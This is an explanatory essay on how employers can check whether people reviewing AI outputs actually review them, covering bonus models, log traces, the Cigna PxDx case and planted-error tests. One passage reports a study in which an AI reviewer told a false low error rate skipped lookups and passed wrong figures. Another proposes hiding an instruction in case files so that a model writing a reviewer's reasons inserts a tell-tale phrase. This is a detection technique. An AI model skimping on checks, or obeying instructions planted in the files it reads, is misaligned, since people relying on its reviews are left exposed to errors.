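Anna can't tell which drafts contain planted errors without checking them, so she has to choose her effort before she knows. Her expected bonus per draft is ρbe, and her best effort is e = ρb, which does not depend on the AI error rate p. With ρ at 5% and b at $10, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 25 cents per draft. While looking for the planted errors, she also finds half of the real ones.

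The impossibility theorems apply to ordinary spot checks but not to planted errors. When the company inspects a random draft, the AI system has probably got it right, and Anna then gets her reward whether or not she read it. A draft with a planted error is always wrong, so she can earn the bonus only by finding the error.

The 25 cents does not cover Anna's basic wage, the work of preparing the planted errors, or the 5% of her time she spends on drafts that serve no customer. The company could plant fewer errors and pay more for each, since planting them in 1% of drafts and paying $50 would give the same effort and the same expected bonus. But the bonus would again be rare and large, and she might miss more of the errors because of the prevalence effect.

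A more basic weakness is that the model assumes how reviewers behave. Yin and colleagues applied the scheme to data from an election survey and from protein research, and calculated that it would need about 80% and 70% less money, respectively, than other methods to reach the same statistical precision. They assumed the same formulas for effort and cost as in the example above. The savings therefore depend on people responding to the bonus as the model predicts, which the calculations did not test.

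### An experiment with bonuses

Real people respond to bonuses, sometimes in ways the employer did not intend. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Thinking Pays Off* that deferring to an AI system can be rational even for someone who would be right more often alone. Suppose Anna earns $1 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, and would give up 10 cents to avoid working out her own answer. She should accept the AI system's answer unless her own would be more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right.

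They tested this on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. Participants saw the AI system's label and its confidence for each image, then either accepted the label or solved the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI system's confidence was low.

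| Group | Accepted the AI label without solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Flat bonus for solving | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The flat bonus cut reliance on the AI system by far the most, yet accuracy fell slightly. Some participants were choosing "solve" and then entering the label they had just seen. One explained that when the AI label matched their own view, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The share of answers that matched the AI label after participants chose to solve rose from 17% to 45%. Part of that rise must be honest agreement, since people who solve nearly every image will often reach the same answer as a system that is often right.

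Holstein and colleagues paid for a visible sign of effort, which participants could produce without making the effort. An insurer that paid Anna for every edit would encourage her to do the same.

The targeted bonus did better because it directed people to the images where they could improve on the AI system. On images where humans normally outperform the AI system, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This supports the Wharton article's advice to prefer AI systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. Targeting helps less with errors that an AI system makes confidently. The targeted group reported higher mental load and finished fewer images, and its overall gain was only one percentage point.

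### When skipping the check makes sense

Even at 25 cents a draft, attention may not be worth buying. In the worked example, the planted-error bonus is worth paying only if an escaped error costs the company more than $5 when p = 10%, or more than $500 when p = 0.1%. Yin and colleagues ask what it takes to keep effort constant as the AI system improves, but a sensible employer would often want less effort when there are fewer errors to find.

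*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when checking stops being worthwhile, using a model that draws on the theory of searching for lost objects. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer needs T minutes on average to find it, and the chance that it is still undetected falls exponentially with search time. Fixing an error takes F minutes. A missed error takes up D minutes later, often of someone else's time.

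An extra minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The reviewer should therefore not check at all if the AI's error rate, p, is below T/(D − F). In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, F is 10 and D is 600, so this threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If p is above the threshold, the best checking time is T × ln(p/threshold).

| AI error rate, p | Best checking time per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
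|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that while p is above the threshold, a better AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. An auditor could mistake the reviewer in the third row, who spends 50 seconds on each draft and misses 85% of the errors, for a rubber-stamper, but this behavior is optimal under the model. Whether a low catch rate is a failure depends on the loss from each escaped error. If that loss were 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would be about 0.08%, and at p = 1% the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft.

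This argument justifies skipping the check only if the employer knows that p is low enough. Lijo calculates that to show an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence, an employer must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Even an AI system with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass this test only about one time in six. So an employer usually has to pay for a lot of careful checking before it can justify skipping the check.

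The model also assumes that the reviewer treats the later loss from an error as their own. But Anna does not lose the ten hours if a wrong decision reaches a customer. Her employer may want her to check for 12 minutes when it is in her own interest not to check at all, which is the moral hazard problem again. Lijo also assumes that there are no false alarms and that each draft contains at most one important error. Under other assumptions about how searching works, escaped errors no longer stay exactly constant.

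### What the models leave out

Reviewers rarely know the error rate p, although Yin and colleagues assume that they do. In the worked example, with a reward of $50 per correct draft, Anna's effort is 0.5 if she thinks p is 1%, but 0.05 if she thinks it is 0.1%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in another model that workers who overrate an AI system may reduce their effort so much that a more capable system produces worse results overall. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, though more slowly.

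Lijo finds a similar imbalance. In the example with the 0.85% threshold, when p is high enough, a reviewer who underestimates the AI system's error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of review time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the escaped errors are counted. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Experience may not correct such beliefs. Qi and Wang cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

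Lijo also tested over-trust, but on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a false rate of 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The result matters for companies that use one AI system to check another, but it is not evidence about people.

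Reviewers also differ, though Yin and colleagues treat them as identical, with a known link between effort and accuracy. If Ben finds checking twice as hard as Anna does, the bonus that holds her effort at 0.5 holds his at 0.25. The differences may be much sharper. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Because each worker picks the option with the highest payoff, a tiny difference in checking ability can lead one person to delegate without checking while a nearly identical colleague checks carefully, even if neither is biased or mistaken. If this is right, a team's average catch rate could hide the fact that some people check well and others do not check at all.

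Professional pride may explain why salaried radiologists find tumours, even though someone on a flat wage would make no effort in Yin and colleagues' model. Pride in careful work rewards the effort itself, so it need not shrink as errors become rare, unlike a reward for correct results. The Wharton article warns that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements to support this. Pride can also do harm. In the experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to care about how they looked followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, and the answers they substituted, which would have looked like independent judgment in a log, were right only about 25% of the time.

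Fear of blame works more like the fine that limited liability rules out. It adds to what Anna loses when an error escapes, and the loss can far exceed her wages. In the worked example, holding her effort at 0.5 when p is 0.1% takes an expected loss of $500 per escaped error. A 1% chance that someone traces the error to her and she loses a job worth $50,000 would be enough, if she thought about it that way. This is one argument for penalties on people who sign. The same reasoning applies to companies. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making an AI system's developers liable for harm with making its operators liable, and finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system.

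## What logs and written records reveal about a review

An employer who wants to monitor reviewers can start with what the software already records, such as how long each case stayed open, how often reviewers disagreed with the AI system, which documents they opened and what they wrote. These records cost almost nothing to collect. The employer can sometimes use them to prove that a reviewer did not examine a case, but rarely to prove that the reviewer did.

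### Time on the case

A very short review time can show that a reviewer did not read the file, because there is a limit to how fast people can read. If a claim file runs to 1,000 words and exists only in the review tool, a reviewer who approves it four seconds after opening it has not read it. A long review time does not prove that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open without reading it.

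A dispute about review times at Cigna, a large American health insurer, draws on internal records of how long its doctors spent on claims. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. One former Cigna doctor said of signing denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

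An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is compatible with a few careful reviews. A doctor who spent 50 seconds on one claim in every 50, and 0.2 seconds on each of the others, would have about the same average. But at most 12% of the claims can have received ten seconds or more, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds.

A Cigna scorecard credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. Forty working days of eight hours contain about 1.15 million seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Reviewers with short recorded times can often object that they did the reading somewhere else, but that explains little here because the limit applies wherever the reading took place. The estimate is based on the number of denials, so it holds even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

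Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other number in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. In the same filing, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial. Its public reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, states that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that it matches codes without algorithms or AI.

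Both sides could be partly right, because they disagree about what the doctors had to check. Ten seconds may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a familiar list, but not to open a patient's file and judge whether the patient needed the test. Somebody has to decide what a review should include before a time log can show that no review took place.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read this requirement as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Because the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true when ruling on the motion, the order does not establish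 what the doctors did. The court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six patients, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

No trial has yet tested the figure. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the court to extend the patients' deadline to apply for class-action status to 29 October 2026. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027.

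PxDx may be too simple to count as AI, but the doctors who used it had the same job as someone who signs an AI system's drafts. Few employers will find review times as short as theirs. A log can't show whether a reviewer who spent 40 seconds on a two-page draft skimmed it or knew exactly where the errors usually are.

### The override rate

A reviewer who never rejects anything looks suspicious, and an employer who knows roughly how often the AI system is wrong can calculate how unlikely that record would be for an attentive reviewer. Suppose that 5% of the AI system's outputs contain errors and that an attentive reviewer catches half of them. Each review then has a 2.5% chance of ending in a correction, so the employer should expect 10 corrections over 400 reviews. The chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.025)⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000.

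If p is only 0.1%, the expected number of corrections falls to 0.2, and an equally attentive reviewer would make none about 82% of the time, compared with 100% for a reviewer who read nothing. A record with no corrections is therefore strong evidence against a reviewer in the first case but almost no evidence in the second.

| AI error rate, p | Expected corrections in 400 reviews | Chance of no corrections | Reviews needed to bring that chance below 5% |
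|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 119 |
| 1% | 2 | 13% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 5,990 |

*All rows assume that the reviewer catches half of the errors and raises no false alarms.*

The result in the first row is good evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors, but not that the reviewer catches none. A reviewer who catches 15% of them would still have about a 5% chance of making no corrections in 400 reviews.

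The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. That assumption would be wrong if the AI system used an outdated price list and all 20 errors in the 400 drafts came from it. A reviewer who knows the new prices will probably catch most of the errors, and one who doesn't will catch none. If half of all attentive reviewers know the new prices, the chance of no corrections is about 50% instead of 1 in 25,000. An employer should find out whether the errors had a common cause before accusing anyone.

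The employer also has to estimate p, the share of drafts that are wrong, without relying on the reviewer's own record, usually by having experts check a random sample of drafts. Complaints are a poor substitute because many people who receive a wrong decision never complain. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. If 10% of denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, even a perfect appeals process would overturn only 0.5% of denials, and an employer who took that as the error rate would underestimate it by a factor of 20.

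A normal override rate does not prove that a reviewer paid attention, because the reviewer could have rejected 10 of 400 drafts at random. An employer can detect this by checking whether the 10 rejected drafts were wrong. If 5% of all drafts are wrong, the chance that a random 10 would include five or more wrong ones is less than 1 in 10,000, whereas most of a careful reviewer's rejections should be right. Checking 10 drafts is far less work than checking 400, but it does not measure what share of the errors the reviewer caught, since the missed errors are among the approved drafts.

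Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's public reply shows how many proposed denials Cigna's doctors refused to sign, or how often they were right to refuse. These figures would be more informative than the average time the doctors spent on each case, if an independent expert had also estimated how many of the proposed denials were mistaken.

### Comments and opened documents

Code reviewers often approve changes without commenting. *The Merge Is the Signature*, by Voss, describes research on code reviews in five large projects, presented in 2024 at ICSME, a conference on software maintenance. Reviewers approved 64.7% of the pull requests without any comment. Those reviews were about three and a half times as likely as commented ones to show what researchers call the "LGTM smell", after the programmers' abbreviation for "looks good to me".

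A lack of comments is still weak evidence against any one reviewer, because reviewers have less to say about good code. That could also explain the falling number of comments in the GitHub study.

A comment is better evidence of engagement if it could apply only to the case under review. A reviewer of claims can write "Checked, looks fine" on every one, but would struggle to note, without reading the invoices, that the second repeats a charge from the first. Even that comment would show only that the reviewer had read the invoices, not the rest of the claim. Similarly, a comment on line 300 of a program doesn't show that the reviewer read the first 299 lines.

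The ICSME research also found that programmers more often changed the code after an approval when the approval had no comments. When that happens, the reviewer's name is attached to code they never saw. Voss points out that some projects also let software merge routine updates with no person involved, and that the history can look the same as it does for human-approved changes. An organisation can fix both problems without measuring anyone's attention by recording the exact version that the reviewer approved, cancelling the approval if the output changes, and permanently labelling automatic approvals.

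A log of opened documents can be stronger evidence than a timer that no review took place. ProPublica reported that PxDx allowed doctors to deny a claim without opening the patient's file. If the doctor's task is to assess the medical record, and the record is available only in that file, a log showing that the doctor never opened it proves that the doctor did not do the review. If the doctor did open the file, the log shows only that they had a chance to read it.

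It also matters which document the reviewer opened. AI agents usually keep a log of their own actions, and reviewers may check this log instead of the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people supervising a web-browsing agent. One participant had the agent order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Under a count of opened documents, this participant would have been recorded as checking the order, although they relied only on the agent's own account. The count should include only evidence that the AI system did not write, such as the cart itself.

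### Stated confidence

Some review tools ask people how sure they are. In three small studies with 12 participants each, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a reason to distrust the answers. In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised several tasks at once. In 10 of 12 attempts, they and the agent miscalculated how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants found the agent's long, repetitive logs tiring to review.

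The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface that listed those requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed. Those who missed an error with the new interface were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than those who missed one with the old interface.

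The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, and the researchers offer a plausible explanation. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so seeing the process more clearly may reassure reviewers even when one of the steps went wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues saw similar overconfidence among programmers who had missed hidden defects.

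The third study also shows how time logs can be misread. Participants became faster with no visible loss of accuracy, so an employer who took shorter reviews as a sign of carelessness would have penalised them for using a better tool.

A reviewer's confidence ratings become useful once an employer can compare them with correct answers. Suppose Anna marks 100 approvals "certain" and 100 "unsure", and an audit finds two errors in the first group and 15 in the second. The employer should then send her "unsure" cases to a colleague. If Ben's approvals contain eight or nine errors in each group, his ratings don't help identify which approvals are more likely to be wrong. A high average confidence rating would not reveal this difference between the two reviewers.

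### Written reasons

Requiring a reason for each decision gives other people something to check. ProPublica reported on Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose insurance plan Cigna managed. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. The letter said the test was not "medically necessary", and its vague wording made van Terheyden suspect that the doctor who signed it had not taken much care. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency.

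The second reason is better evidence of a review because it refers to this patient's records. But it is a bad reason, because his doctor needed the test to document the deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A specific reason can show that somebody looked at a case, but not that they judged it well. It is useful mainly because an outsider can see what is wrong with it, which is impossible with a bare "not medically necessary".

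To show that they went beyond the AI system's draft, reviewers should give a reason that includes a relevant fact from the source documents that the draft left out. If Anna writes that a repair took place two days after the policy expired, and the draft gave neither date, she must have got the dates from the file. Until recently, an employer could have been fairly sure that she had read the file.

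A reviewer could now give the file to a language model and ask it to write the reason for her decision. The result would be specific, fluent and different for every case. Searching for stock phrases wouldn't detect it, and neither would checking whether it includes facts from the file that aren't in the draft. A reason like this shows only that a person or an AI system processed the file.

To catch reviewers who have a language model write their reasons, an organisation could try hiding an instruction in the case file. The instruction, which a person would not notice but a model would process, tells the model to include an unusual phrase in anything it writes about the case. If the phrase appears in a reviewer's reason, a model very probably wrote it. The phrase has to be rare enough that honest reviewers are unlikely to use it by chance. If it appears in one of every 1,000 reasons people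 write themselves, a check of 20,000 such reasons would falsely flag about 20. Requiring two such phrases, if they are independent, would cut the chance of even one false flag to about 2%.

The reviewer may have used a model even if the phrase is missing, because the model may have ignored the instruction or the reviewer may have deleted the phrase. If the phrase does appear, it shows that the reviewer used a model, but they may still have reviewed the case properly. They might have read the whole file, reached their own decision and asked a model to turn their notes into tidy sentences. A manager could check by asking the reviewer about the case soon afterwards, because even a careful reviewer will forget details after a few days.

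### A verdict before the AI system's answer

An organisation can design a review to produce better evidence than the records left by ordinary work. For instance, it can have the reviewer enter a verdict before seeing the AI system's answer. The reviewer then sees the answer and can keep or change the verdict. The software stores both verdicts, so an auditor can count how often the reviewer switches to the AI system's answer.

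A reviewer's first verdict, recorded before she sees the AI system's answer, is valuable because she cannot have copied it. If Anna's first verdict matches the system's answer, that is some evidence that she examined the case. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and she is right 80% of the time and the system 90%. If their errors are unrelated, her first verdicts will match the system's answers in about 74 cases. Ben, who flips a coin, will match in about 50, and his chance of matching in at least 74 is about one in a million.

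The auditor has to choose the comparison carefully, because if the AI system recommends payment for 90% of claims, Ben can match it 90% of the time by always entering "pay". A match in a single case could also be a lucky guess, so first verdicts show how a reviewer usually works, not whether they examined a particular file.

The number of switches is harder to interpret. The table continues the example with Anna and adds a second AI system that is right only half the time.

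| Per 100 cases | AI system right 90% of the time | AI system right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's first verdict differs from the AI system's answer | 26 | 50 |
| Anna was right in those cases | 8 | 40 |
| Anna's final accuracy if she always switches | 90% | 50% |
| Anna's final accuracy if she never switches | 80% | 80% |

Always switching to the AI's answer looks like rubber-stamping, but it gives better results than never switching if the system is the better one, and is a serious mistake if it is the worse one. An auditor who knows only that Anna switched in every disagreement can't tell whether she did well. The auditor also needs the correct answers to at least some of the disputed cases, which are a minority of all cases and include every one in which switching could have mattered.

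Many researchers have also hoped that having people give their own verdict before seeing the AI's answer would improve decisions by making them think for themselves, an approach known as cognitive forcing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that found no such benefit. In the trial, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI system's answer first, and half gave their own verdict first and could then revise it.

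The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then set its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, they also showed images that did not match the sounds, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who gave their verdict first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI system's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that giving a verdict first helped.

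The stored first verdicts did not become significantly less accurate as the AI system got worse, so the participants could still tell normal sounds from abnormal ones. But after seeing the system's wrong answers, they gave up some of their own correct ones, and in the three later blocks they did worse than they had unaided. They also became less confident in their first verdicts. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the system because they had heard that it was 96% accurate.

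Schlicker and colleagues had expected a benefit partly because of earlier work they cite. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and a 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues reported less overreliance when people saw only partial explanations. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the trial, because partial explanations are a different technique and people who rely less on AI don't always decide better, as Holstein and colleagues found when they paid participants to solve images themselves. The trial also tested an unusual situation, in which a system failed completely within 40 recordings and always in the same order. Reviewers who have access to the patient, or training in how to oversee AI, might be better at resisting bad advice.

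Recording a reviewer's verdict before showing the AI system's answer can help an auditor, even if it does not improve accuracy. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. A hospital that compared first verdicts with the AI system's answers would probably have noticed the decline, because the two should have disagreed much more often by the last block. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures. First verdicts would give them data for this, but reviews would take longer. An organisation could limit the extra time by hiding the AI system's answer in only a random share of cases.

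This method suits questions with short answers. Anna can enter "pay" or "refuse" and an amount before she sees a drafted decision, but a lawyer can't write a 30-page contract to check one. The lawyer could still list in advance the clauses the contract must contain, and the auditor could compare that list with the contract the lawyer later approved.

### What happens when managers score the traces

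Most of these traces are more informative when nobody is paid or punished for them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers could aim for any of these traces, as some participants in Holstein and colleagues' study aimed for the bonus for solving images themselves.

| Trace | Easy way to produce it without a review | What an employer could check instead |
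|---|---|---|
| Time on the case | Leave the case open | Only times too short for any reading |
| Override rate | Reject outputs at random | Whether the rejected outputs were wrong |
| Comments | Reuse general remarks | Whether the comment fits only this case |
| Opened documents | Open every file and close it again | Whether the reviewer can state a fact found only there |
| Stated confidence | Give every case the same rating | Whether "certain" cases contain fewer errors |
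| Written reasons | Ask a language model to write them | Whether the reviewer can explain the decision in person |
| Verdict before the AI answer | Guess, then switch | Whether first verdicts are better than guesses |

The checks in the last column take more work, because most of them require someone to know the right answer or to talk to the reviewer. They are also harder to cheat, because Ben can't consistently reject the right drafts unless he does his job and finds the errors.

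A reviewer can distort the record of a review without meaning to deceive anyone. If a manager starts counting comments, a reviewer may write more of them to show that she is working, which leaves her less time to read. Speed targets harm the review more directly. ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but a doctor who regularly sees that a colleague has cleared twice as many cases may still feel some pressure to hurry.

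Logs can remain more informative if employers use them to choose which cases to investigate and keep them out of pay and appraisals. If a reviewer approved an output after four seconds, someone would then check the output instead of automatically penalizing the reviewer. Reviewers will still adapt if they learn what triggers a check. If they know that the software flags approvals made in under 30 seconds, many may start waiting until 31 seconds to approve. Employers can look for a cluster of approvals just above the limit, since honest reading times depend on the length and difficulty of the file and should not cluster there.

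## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Most checks on a reviewer's records need somebody who knows the right answer. An employer can arrange this in advance by planting errors, which some sources call seeded errors or sentinel tasks. A reviewer who approves a draft with a planted error has missed it, however long the file was open. If the reviewer usually rejects such drafts, they probably find real errors too, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones.

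### Building and placing the errors

To test its claims handlers, Anna's company could first list the errors its AI system makes that would harm a customer, such as a wrong amount or a misread exclusion. Experts can compile this list and estimate how common each type is by checking a random sample of ordinary drafts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for overseeing AI systems that write and test software, recommends reporting results for each type of fault instead of a single figure, because a checker may share the AI system's blind spots for one type but not another.

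The company then needs wrong drafts. Yin and colleagues, whose bonus scheme depends on planted errors, describe two ways to get such drafts. The company can alter a correct draft, for example by moving the date of an accident outside the period of cover. This takes little effort, but the error may not look like one the AI system would make. Or the company can reuse a past draft that the system got wrong and a person corrected. Because the mistake is the system's own, reviewers can't tell from the draft's style that it was planted, but the company needs a stock of these drafts and can't produce a particular type of error on demand.

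Planted errors in numbers have to be large enough that a careful reviewer would reject them, but small enough that a careless one could miss them. If a repair should cost $2,000, a careful handler might reasonably accept a draft that lists it at $2,010, and even a careless one would notice $200,000.

Software then decides at random, separately for each draft, whether to replace it with a planted one. A fixed rule, such as replacing every 33rd draft, would be easier to run, but Ben could learn it. With a 3% chance per draft, 1,000 drafts contain 30 planted errors on average, and 20 to 40 would be normal. If an automatic filter removes some drafts before Anna sees them, it must let the planted ones through so that the company tests the human review and not the filter.

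When Anna decides on a draft, the software records her verdict and what she marked as wrong. If she rejects a draft because of a misspelled name, she has not found the wrong amount. Whatever she decides, the software withdraws the planted draft before it can take effect. It then shows her the AI system's real draft for the same claim, which still needs review.

### Scoring with clean cases

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every draft. To prevent this from earning a good score, the company also includes drafts that its experts have confirmed are right. Ghanem calls these matched flaw-free controls, meaning they resemble the planted drafts in everything except the error. Ordinary drafts are less suitable for this purpose, because some that Anna rejects will really be wrong.

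A simple score is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. The table shows invented results for 30 planted errors and 60 clean drafts.

| Reviewer | Planted errors rejected | Clean drafts rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 of 30 (80%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 75 points |
| Ben, rejecting 30% at random | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 0 points |
| Rejecting everything | 30 of 30 (100%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 points |
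| Approving everything | 0 of 30 (0%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0 points |

A reviewer who decides without reading the drafts will score about zero, however many they reject. The company might still want to see the rates of missed errors and false alarms separately, since a missed error may cost a customer thousands of dollars, while a false alarm may take ten minutes of a colleague's time.

### How many planted errors are enough

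Anna caught 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, but chance plays a large part in a test this short. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with her result, runs from about 61% to 92%. If 3% of the AI system's drafts are wrong, the ones she misses could make up 0.2% to 1.2% of all drafts.

Showing that a reviewer is very good takes more evidence. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that Anna catches at least 95% of errors. She has to catch 59 planted errors out of 59, because a reviewer whose true catch rate was exactly 95% would do that with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For 58 out of 58, the probability would be just above 5%. If the company allows her a miss or two, it has to plant more errors.

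| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Working days at three a day | Chance of passing with a true catch rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 20 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 31 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 42 | 55% |

As the last column shows, a reviewer who catches 98% of errors would fail the shortest version of the test about 70% of the time, even though that catch rate is better than the standard requires. The company must choose a row before it begins testing. If it started with 59 planted errors and extended the test whenever Anna missed one, she would get several chances to pass, and the confidence would be lower than 95%.

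A large enough sample is much easier to get for a team. If 20 handlers review 30 planted errors each and catch 480 of the 600, the team's catch rate is again 80%, but the interval is only about 77% to 83%. The company can therefore use a month of testing to estimate fairly precisely what share of errors the whole team lets through.

It is hard to tell from the same data which handlers are missing errors. If all 20 handlers had a true catch rate of exactly 80% and each reviewed 30 planted errors, luck alone would typically give the worst of them about 20 catches and the best about 28. The lowest scorer would be no worse than the others, so a manager would have no reason to single them out for retraining. The team could also catch 95% of the errors while one handler approved everything, provided that the other 19 never missed any. A short test can therefore be enough to certify a team, but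 certifying an individual handler takes weeks of testing.

Even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors approves one wrong draft in 20, and her score can't show which one.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have tested their staff this way for more than 20 years, and the idea is older. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspectors. At a checkpoint, a security officer, or screener, examines X-ray images of passengers' bags. Threat image projection, or TIP, occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag.

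If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the projected image. If it wasn't, somebody searches the bag. A screener who doesn't respond in time sees a message that they missed a projected image, according to Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. The projected bomb isn't in the actual bag, so missing it endangers nobody.

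Agence Europe reported that an EU regulation in force from 1 February 2008 set performance requirements for threat image projection (TIP) and required regular updates to its image library. Some airports use software that clears simple images without showing them to a person. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids this software to clear any image that contains a projected threat.

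When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme, managers at each airport had to check TIP results every month. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) explains that screeners who found less than a secret target share of the images had to take remedial training. Officials also used the results to adjust the image library, replacing images that nearly everyone found and reconsidering those that people often missed.

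The programme had large gaps. Nearly 14% of airports sent in no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so staff had switched TIP off for long periods. Others had old machines, and somebody had to copy the results from them by hand. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had no process for noticing when an airport's results were missing. An organisation that claims to plant errors should therefore be able to show that its system for planting them was switched on.

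### What the airport studies found

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of TIP, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Buser and colleagues asked how many images an airport needs to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first impression or for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect somebody's job.

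| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
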